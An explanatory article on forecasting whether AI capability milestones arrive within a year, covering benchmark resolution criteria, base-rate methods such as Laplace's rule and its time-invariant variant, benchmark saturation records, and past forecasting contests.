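# Forecasting AI capability milestones within twelve months: base rates, first-mover advantage and chip export controls

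## What a twelve-month milestone forecast asks

AI capability forecasting assigns probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Forecasters work from surveys of experts, trends in computing power and test scores, and websites where people bet on the outcome. Many of their forecasts look only a year ahead. For example, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a yearly survey in which anyone can predict test scores, company revenues and public opinion. A forecast about a single capability specifies a capability milestone and a window. The milestone is a stated thing an AI system can do, plus a test that settles whether and when a system did it. The window is the fixed period within which the milestone must be reached to count.

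A real example is *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a site where users trade play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. It pays out on YES if at least one model scores at or above the human baseline in 2026, with ARC-AGI-3's creators as judges. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. Manifold's price stood at 16% before the September 2026 results came in.

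### Settling the question before answering it

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding later whether the answer was yes or no. The criteria above prove inadequate when applied, starting with the words "human baseline". At launch, a model's score depended on how few actions it took on each level compared with the second-best human player. No level could earn more than 100%, so a model had to at least equal that player on every level to match the baseline. One Manifold trader finished a game's eight levels in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because a couple of levels took too many actions.

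In April 2026, after people had already bet on ARC-AGI-3 scores, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, ARC Prize, changed how it calculates them. It replaced the second-best player with the median player as the human baseline and raised the cap per level to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rule one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The creator of a sister market, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, was openly annoyed but adopted the new rules because nobody outside ARC Prize could calculate scores under the old ones. Some question writers plan for such changes. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses a measure from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50%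 success rate. If METR replaces its task set with a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the market follows the new set.

The test setup can matter even more than the scoring. ARC Prize uses two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a test. Its Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features that its developer built for long tasks, mainly keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and condensing a long history so that it still fits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra's result would therefore settle the question "will any model pass 90%?" as a yes only if the question allows the Provider Adapter.

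The human-baseline question is also ambiguous. With the adapter and at its maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize called surpassing human parity in efficiency, but its overall score was 98.6%. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, has a score of 100.00% dated 17 November in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapter to reach that score. Depending on how the question is read, a model met the human baseline in September, met it in November, or has not yet met it.

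Both setups are defensible. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the adapter comes closer to what a paying customer can get out of the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the second case in July, arguing that the official harness had held back its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, considers general settings fair if they are open to every customer, but rejects harnesses built for this one test. A forecaster writing a question should specify which harness applies.

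Questions about which lab will be first also need rules for assigning credit. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26%, Google at 23% and everyone else at 18% when its creator noticed a gap in the criteria. An outsider had scored about 80% on the public games, which anyone can practise on, by wrapping a fairly simple harness around Anthropic's Opus 4.6. If such an entry won, the credit could go to the outsider, to Anthropic or to nobody. The creator leaned towards crediting nobody, fearing that the market would otherwise measure who submitted a harness first. The rules for Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* list the companies that do not count as new, and allow a tie for first place but not for second.

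A developer may also have an unreleased model that meets the milestone and not disclose it. ARC Prize tests mainly public models. When it tests an unreleased one, it commits to publishing the score within 30 days of the model's public release, which could be long after the test. Forecasting any question that depends on its leaderboard therefore partly means predicting developers' release decisions.

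The closing date also matters. In the sister market on 50%, traders put the chance at 52% by the end of 2026 and 81% by the end of June 2027, a rise of 29 points for six more months. A question that opens in spring and closes at New Year covers about nine months, so its price needs adjusting before it can be read as a one-year forecast.

Wording has the same effect on broader questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that much disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definition, so careful criteria remove only part of the uncertainty.

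### Frontier models and their makers

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. Nearly all of today's frontier models are descendants of the large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, which builds general ability, the model predicts each next fragment in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the many billions of numbers inside it) to improve later predictions. Post-training then tunes the model for particular tasks, using examples of good answers and practice on problems that a person or a program can grade. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from post-training.

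Both stages run on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Developers often count it in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the same report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a one followed by 26 zeros. With more compute, a developer can train a bigger model on more data and try more designs before choosing one. It can also let the finished model work longer on each problem, which gets expensive. GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, even though ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000.

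Lawmakers and question writers often use compute to decide who is at the frontier because it is easy to count. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The law classes frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million as "large frontier developers" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). More and more models cross a fixed threshold like this one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects about 81 models beyond 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, but only 14 to 16 within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. *Long list of AI questions* uses a looser relative threshold, counting a lab as leading if it has trained a model within a factor of a hundred of the largest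 run at some point in the past two years.

Lists of names also become outdated. In April 2023, a forecasting question that Manifold copied from the site Metaculus listed four frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with roughly ten times more training compute. Neither list included a Chinese company.

At the end of 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). In ARC Prize's results since June, every ARC-AGI-3 score above 11% belongs to one of these three. xAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse) are behind them. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

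### Probabilities and how to score them

A forecast of 16% means that, if the forecaster is well calibrated, about 16 of every 100 events given that probability will happen. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The set of events treated as similar is called the reference class, and choosing it takes most of the judgement. For the ARC-AGI-3 question, one could use the earlier benchmarks in the same series, which are closely related but number only two, or every well-known AI benchmark. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models reach the top of the scale and the test no longer distinguishes between them. That suggests a fairly high starting probability, though people tend to remember the benchmarks that models went on to beat. The forecaster then adjusts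 the base rate for the particulars of the case, such as a steep recent trend or a strong model due out soon.

Once the outcome is in, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. For a forecast of 16%:

- the event happens: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71
- the event does not happen: (0.16 − 0)² = 0.03

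The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some sources add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so two sources' figures may not be directly comparable.) Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for stating their real beliefs. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a sound forecast of 16% will look bad about one time in six, so averages over many questions are a better measure.

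### Three questions about one milestone

In business writing, first-mover advantage is the benefit a company gains by entering a market before its rivals. For AI milestones, the narrower question is whether reaching a capability first helps a developer stay ahead. It might help if the new model brings in money and users or speeds up the developer's own research, but it might not if rivals can learn from published results or use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer that gets there first is the leader, any later one is a follower, and the time between them is the lag. If a follower reaches the leader's June level in December, its backward-looking lag is six months. Its forward-looking lag is the time it will need to reach the leader's December level. If progress has sped up in the meantime, that could be longer or shorter than six months, depending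 on whether the follower has sped up too.

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or large amounts of their computing power, to restricted countries and their companies. Of these countries, China matters most for AI milestones. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips has to train smaller models, take longer, use weaker chips or remotely use chips in someone else's data centre, often in another country. The controls do little to slow OpenAI or Google, and they take time to slow Chinese companies because the chips a company already owns keep working.

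A forecast about a milestone therefore splits into three:

1. Will any developer reach it within the window?
2. Will a second leading lab reach it within the window?
3. Will a developer under export controls reach it within the window?

The answer to a milestone forecast can depend heavily on which developers it covers. By the dates in ARC Prize's results, OpenAI passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3 on 2 September 2026, Anthropic on 28 September and Google on 13 October, while the best Chinese score up to 20 November was DeepSeek's 5.81%. Some of that gap may come from what ARC Prize chose to test, since its list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. Those missing scores can settle a forecast about the leaderboard, but they are weak evidence about what the two models can do.

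The chance that a second leading lab reaches the milestone in time equals the chance that one lab reaches it, multiplied by the chance that another leading lab then follows in the time remaining. That second chance depends heavily on when the first lab gets there. Anthropic followed OpenAI past 50% after 26 days. If OpenAI had passed 50% in mid-December, the same gap would have put Anthropic in January, too late to count for that year.

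For developers under export controls, the choice of measure alone can determine the answer. On a Manifold question about inputs, traders gave a 73% chance that credible media would report, before 2027, a training run in China above 10^26 FLOP. Other questions depend on what "frontier" means. On Metaculus, which combines probabilities submitted by forecasters, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) resolved Yes in February 2024, five weeks after it opened, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes that May. Two years later, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treated it as unsettled whether a Chinese lab would take and hold first place on a major leaderboard.

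## How often milestones have arrived within a year

Base rates for AI milestones rest on small counts of past events. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere calls historical frequencies a pillar of the forecasting style associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and asks for far more systematic records of AI progress than exist. Small counts make dividing successes by attempts unreliable. If no model has reached a milestone in two years of trying, that method gives a probability of zero for the third year, which is too low.

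### From a count to a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession, which says that after S successes in T attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (S + 1)/(T + 2). The formula comes from treating every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first attempt and then updating on the record. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If a milestone has not arrived in either of two years, the rule gives it a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, chance of arriving in the next year.

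That figure depends on calling a year one attempt. If a month is one attempt, 24 failed months give a 32% chance of at least one success in the next twelve, though the history is exactly the same. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, got rid of the problem by treating time as continuous. Their derivation has four steps:

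1. Suppose events arrive at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing exactly k events in T years is then proportional to λ^k · e^(−λT). This is the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events over time.
2. Before looking at the record, weight each possible rate by 1/λ. Only this weighting stays the same when a forecaster switches from years to months.
3. Multiply the two together. The result is a gamma distribution for λ, a curve that is wide when the record is short and narrows as events accumulate.
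4. If the rate were known, the chance of no event in the next t years would be e^(−λt). Averaging that over the gamma distribution gives (T/(T + t))^k.

With k = 0 the last formula gives a 100% chance of no event, which is the old absurdity again. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual event to the record, so that:

P(at least one event in the next t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + 1)

Two years without an event now give a probability of 1 − 2/3, or one in three, of at least one event in the next year. Laplace's original rule approaches the same answer as the two years are divided into ever shorter trials. Three events in four years would give 1 − (4/5)^4, or 59%. A forecaster who starts the observation period at the first known event has to leave that event out of the count k, because choosing that starting point guarantees it.

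The choice of forecasting rule hardly matters when the record is long enough. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile goes seven and a half years without a large earthquake. Using only the last three earthquakes, their formula gives 38% and Laplace's rule applied month by month gives 24%. Using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, the figures are 44% and 40%. No class of AI milestones has a record like that, so forecasts still depend heavily on the assumptions built into the rule.

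Laplace's rule of succession is least reliable for ambitious new goals. After a single year without the event, the formula gives a 50% chance that it will happen in the next, whether the goal is a slightly better chatbot or a cure for ageing. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the error to the rule's first step, which assigns even odds to something that has never happened, and recommends taking a lower starting probability from comparable cases.

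### Growing effort

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies that recommendation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Applied from 1956, when AI research began, Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. After 64 years of failure, it still gives a 20% chance of success by 2036.

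Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), if the prior contains one virtual success. To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with several kinds of past project, including eleven big scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years. He arrives at a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and grants that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three. At 1/300, 64 years without AGI only lower the yearly chance to 1/364, which gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

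So far a trial has been a calendar year, which treats 1957 and 2020 as equally good opportunities. Davidson then redefines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and the estimate rises to 8%. Defining it as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run raises the central estimate to 15%, partly because in that case Davidson gives weight to counting trials from much later than 1956. The estimates rise because inputs to AI have grown unusually fast, so each year contains more trials than a year of ordinary research does. The low case for compute assumes that the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million, which implies roughly 2,000-fold growth from GPT-3 in 2020. The largest runs had reached most of that growth by 2025.

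A simpler calculation shows how large the effect can be over one year. If the effort going into a milestone grows 2.5-fold every year and this year's effort is 1, last year's was 0.4, the year before's was 0.16, and total effort so far is 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67. Next year's effort will be 2.5, which is 1.5 times all past effort. With effort in place of time in the formula and no event so far, the chance for next year is 1 − 1/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, compared with 33% on calendar time after two event-free years.

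If effort grows by a factor of g each year, the estimated chance that a milestone arrives within the next year is 1 − 1/g. This estimate doesn't depend on how many years have already passed without success. With g = 2.5, it is still 60% after five failures in a row, which would have had only a 1% chance if 60% had been right each time. Forecasters should therefore be suspicious of the estimate. The calculation assumes that every unit of effort has the same chance of success, so an extra thousand chips help as much in a field with a million as in a field with two thousand.

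Davidson's percentage trials drop that assumption. At 2.5-fold annual growth, every year contains about 92 steps of 1%, so two event-free years bring the estimate back to one in three. Whether the estimate is closer to 33% or 60% depends on how quickly returns to effort diminish. The history Davidson cites supports steep diminishing returns, since the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. The case for going above 33% is strongest when effort has recently sped up, because the earlier failures then happened under conditions that no longer hold.

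### Hard benchmarks

The first reference class needs an inclusion rule before any counting, or the count will favour tests that people remember because models beat them. The maintainers of two benchmark families, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, run or verify scores themselves and keep a dated history. A benchmark from either family qualifies if it launched in 2024 or 2025, so that its first twelve months are over, and if the best models scored below 10% soon after launch. Three benchmarks qualify. A benchmark passes if a model or system gets an accepted score at or above the bar within twelve months of launch, on whichever version of the test is then current. The two bars are 50% and 85%, the second of which Metaculus used in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*

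ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025, according to the dates on ARC Prize's blog. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed and has to apply the same transformation to a new one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May. By 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) reported, the best verified commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, and a system from the company Poetiq that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to draft, check and revise answers had reached 54%. Passing 50% therefore took under nine months, while reaching 85% took thirteen. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and displaced a Gemini model on 84.6%, and There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* dates the result to 23 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, has 83.3% in the same table, so a milestone of 80% would probably have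 been reached within twelve months.

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. The base set, Tiers 1 to 3, came out in late 2024 and ranges from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Scores on it took about 16 months to climb from near zero to 50%, longer than a year, according to AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026). Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems, followed in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records xAI's Grok 4 at 2% that month, though eight of its 48 attempts had technical errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-5 Pro at 13%, and the v1 results later show Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March. Google's "AI co-mathematician",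 a system of cooperating agents, then scored 48%, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*.

In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* then disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version of the test came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of all problems, with 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 repaired and 7 removed. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Digital Applied (2026), which put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 88% on Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score, which had been 48% on the uncorrected test, therefore passed both bars less than three weeks before the first twelve months ended on 1 July.

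The faulty problems also make the earlier scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March, eight months after launch, was 18 problems out of 48. If it got no credit on the faulty problems, it had solved 55% to 60% of the sound ones. On the same assumption, Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 in late 2025, about a year after the benchmark's release, would have been about 57% to 67% of the sound problems. The miss recorded for Tiers 1 to 3 could therefore be due to wrong answer keys. So could the "No" on the Metaculus question, since a perfect solver might not have reached 85% with a third of the problems fatally flawed. Metaculus later annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*.

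Two benchmarks from 2026 do not meet the rule because their windows are still open. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, launched on 25 March. In the following weeks GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup in July. In early September GPT-6 Astra passed 50% with either harness, and passed 85% only with the Provider Adapter. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more moves than people even after they learned to win. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of unsolved problems, appeared in the autumn with a top score of 3%.

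| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | Time to 50% | Time to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | late 2024 | near 0% | about 16 months | about 19 months (corrected test) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | under 9 months | 13 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 2% | under 12 months (corrected test) | under 12 months (corrected test) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 5 months | 5 months (Provider Adapter only) |
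| FrontierMath Erdős | autumn 2026 | 3% | not yet | not yet |

Of the three benchmarks that meet the rule, two passed 50% within a year and one passed 85%. Laplace's rule gives rates of 3/5, or 60%, and 2/5, or 40%. Counting ARC-AGI-3 because it has already passed, while leaving out FrontierMath Erdős because it hasn't, would bias the rate upwards. The gamma-Poisson formula can include both without this bias. It uses the number of passes and the total time the benchmarks spent below the bar. At the 50% bar, the five benchmarks have four passes in about 44 months, or 3.7 years, so the chance that a new one passes within a year is 1 − (3.7/4.7)^5, or 70%. At the 85% bar, the chance is 65% if the Provider Adapter counts and 55% if it doesn't.

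These pooled figures assume a constant rate, which is wrong in detail because the best score on a test won't go from 2% to 50% in a week. They also depend on how far back the reference class goes. The original ARC test dates from 2019, and according to ARC Prize's history of its contests, the winners scored 30% in 2023 and the best entry scored 53% in 2024. Including this test adds five years of waiting and one pass, which lowers the 70% estimate to 48%. A forecaster can justify leaving it out, because far less effort went into AI in 2019 than now and contest entries run on little computing power. But that choice is a matter of judgment, and it changes the estimate by more than 20 points.

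### Objections to the benchmark count

Benchmark designers pick tasks that look reachable. People had to be able to finish every ARC-AGI-3 game, and every problem in FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4 has an answer that its author already knows. A test that nobody could make progress on would not attract model developers, and its makers would have little to publish. So the 60–70% rate applies to tasks that some person can already do and that somebody has turned into a scoreable test, and it is not a suitable base rate for work that no human has done.

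The other common complaint is that laboratories train for the tests. This can be checked directly on FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for and can mostly see. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI can see, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1 to 3 the gap was reversed, at 42% on problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds and 52% on the rest. Neither gap is statistically significant. The Tier 4 comparison is more informative, because OpenAI has all the questions for Tiers 1 to 3 and lacks only some of the solutions. It is evidence against plain memorisation, but it can't rule out practice on similar problems, which would help equally on both sets.

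While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize staff noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned the correct colours for the numbers in the grid, though the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, and that a model can overfit to a private test set that resembles the public one closely enough. They couldn't say how much this raised scores or whether it was deliberate.

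If developers aim at famous tests, models reach milestones on those tests sooner. The base rate already includes this effect, so it is no reason to lower the probability for a question like "will any model score 50%?" The 70% rate is too high for a capability that no developer has a test for, such as managing a hospital's supply chain, and the benchmark record doesn't show by how much.

The small size of the class is harder to fix. Under Laplace's assumptions, two passes out of three give a 90% probability that the true pass rate is between 25% and 90%. With one pass out of three, the range is 10% to 75%. Ten more equally comparable benchmarks would narrow these ranges, but widening the class brings in tests that were easier at launch, older or less carefully run. The ranges also leave out the error from the annulled question and the corrected answer keys.

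### Open problems on fixed lists

Famous unsolved problems are a cleaner reference class in one way, since nobody can train on the answer, but they are easy to count badly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about whether certain networks always contain a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. We can infer little from this about how often AI solves open problems, because people started treating the conjecture as an AI milestone only after it was reported solved. To estimate a base rate, we need a list of problems that was fixed beforehand and still includes the ones AI failed to solve.

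*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that tracks his conjectures listed 652 as open, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 that were open as of August 2026. To score, an AI has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Five AI systems tried, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

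The list is valuable because Bloom picked its problems for significance and difficulty, so it directly tests the objection about reachable tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once a person or an AI made a modest effort, while others became central to whole areas of mathematics. A count of "Erdős problems solved by AI" would mix the two. A model that scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, scores 3% when the problems are not guaranteed to have a known answer.

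Laplace's rule on two out of 68 gives 4%, which is probably low for a twelve-month forecast about any one problem on the list. It reflects a single round of attempts by models available in the autumn of 2026, with spending capped at about $20,000 per system for the whole test, less than some of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3. A developer who wanted to solve one particular conjecture could spend a thousand times the budget on it, and stronger models will come out during the year. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were even lower, and they were out of date five months later.

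GPT-5.4 Pro solved nothing on Epoch's other list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, when it came out in March 2026. Within the month, according to AI Beat, one of the problems had been solved, and when Epoch tried again with its own setup and suitable prompts, three other models could solve it too, including GPT-5.4 at its highest ordinary effort setting. The capability already existed when GPT-5.4 Pro scored zero, but eliciting it took the right prompt. A forecaster who treats today's failures as a record of what today's models can't do will therefore somewhat underestimate the coming year's progress.

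The wording of the question matters even more. Suppose each of the 68 problems independently had a 3% chance of being solved within a year. The chance that at least one would be solved is then 1 − 0.97^68, or 87%. That figure would be lower if the outcomes were linked, as they would be if they all depended on whether one much stronger model appears. But the gap between the two probabilities would still be large, and headlines about AI and mathematics are nearly always about the easier question of whether any problem has been solved.

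According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem on Epoch's open-problems list counts as solved by AI if the resolution was primarily AI-generated, and leaves the list if people did most of the work. This rule is sensible for testing AI, but it raises the base rate by shrinking the denominator. If the list had 20 problems and mathematicians solved five while AI solved three, the AI's rate would be three out of 15, but a forecaster at the start of the year should have predicted three out of 20.

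### Developers' own target dates

Developers have announced target dates for very few AI capabilities, so these targets provide little evidence, even though developers know their own plans, unreleased models and budgets. The clearest case is OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, an AI that can take on the kind of research task a person would hand to a junior colleague. OpenAI announced that month that it had met the goal, and it is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

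Laplace's rule on one success out of one gives 67%, with a 90% range from 22% to 97%, which is too wide to be very informative. Even the one success is debatable, because the company that set the target also decided whether it had reached it, and "intern" leaves more room for judgement than a score on a fixed test. An outside forecaster writing a question about it in advance would have had to specify tasks, a success rate and a judge.

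Sarma and colleagues mention that, as of early 2026, leaders of frontier laboratories put AGI one to four years away. These are predictions more than commitments, and hardly any have reached their target dates. They will be hard to score because people define AGI differently.

Selection probably inflates the success rate in this class, because a company has more reason to publish a target it expects to hit than to remind anyone of one it has dropped. Sempere's wish list of AI datasets includes chip prices, model sizes, company valuations and the number of laboratories near the largest training run, but no register of announced deadlines. Without one, a forecaster who counts from memory will find mainly publicised successes and a few conspicuous misses. For now, it's safer to treat a developer's target as information about its intentions, and forecasters have to judge how much that raises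 the probability of the milestone.

### Choosing between the classes

The table compares the estimates. Each range is the middle 90% of the probability distribution for the true yearly chance, under either Laplace's assumptions or Sevilla and Erdil's, given such a short record.

| What the forecaster treats the milestone as | Record | Chance within a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something nobody has done in two years of trying | 0 events | 33% | 3–78% |
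| The same, with effort growing 2.5-fold and every unit of effort equal | 0 events | 60% | |
| A new hard benchmark reaching 50% | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25–90% |
| A new hard benchmark reaching 85% | 1 of 3 | 40% | 10–75% |
| One particular open problem on a fixed list | 2 of 68 | 4% | 1–9% |
| A developer's public target date | 1 of 1 | 67% | 22–97% |

Most of the rows are near even odds, partly because of how AI developed in these years and partly because the rules give values near one half when there is almost no record. The exception is open problems, the only class with a sizeable number of cases and the only one in which nobody had already achieved the milestone.

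Davidson lists several reference classes, gets an estimate from each, and weights them by how much they have in common with the case at hand. For example, one could ask whether any model will reach 50% on FrontierMath Erdős within a year of its launch. The benchmark is new and hard and has a low first score, like ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4, and the pooled rate for that class is 70%. It is also a list of important unsolved problems, which puts it in the 4% class, and because half the problems would have to be solved, the estimate from that class is close to zero. Equal weights give about 35%, which is far from the estimate for either class.

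Whether the earlier record applies to this benchmark depends on why models mastered the earlier ones quickly. If the cause was general improvement in the models, scores on this benchmark should follow the same curve after some delay. If the cause was that people had already solved the tasks, and correct answers were never far from the training data, the earlier record doesn't apply. The two solved problems are weak evidence for the first explanation, since a model that could only recombine known answers should have solved neither. A forecaster might therefore reasonably go somewhat above 35%, but the base rates alone aren't enough to determine how far.

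## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Base rates leave a wide range, and forecasters narrow it by judging the case at hand. The best check on that judgement is a scored forecast, a number written down in advance and later compared with the result.

There are few comparisons of AI forecasts with what actually happened. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Nobody will be able to score the most quoted forecasts for decades, and they change a lot in the meantime. Between one large survey and the next, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts over one to three years do have a track record, most of which begins in 2021.

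### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had professional forecasters on the site Hypermind predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the first forecasts were poor. On MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%, forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and models reached 68%. Forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Video recognition improved slightly faster than expected, while robustness, meaning how well an image classifier copes with deliberately altered pictures, improved more slowly than expected.

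Two circumstances partly excuse the forecasters' error. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, and the 50.3% score came from a model called Minerva that appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and put no limits on the forecast's shape. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

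One of Steinhardt's readers suggested that the speed at which scores rise after a benchmark is introduced could have been a helpful base rate. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

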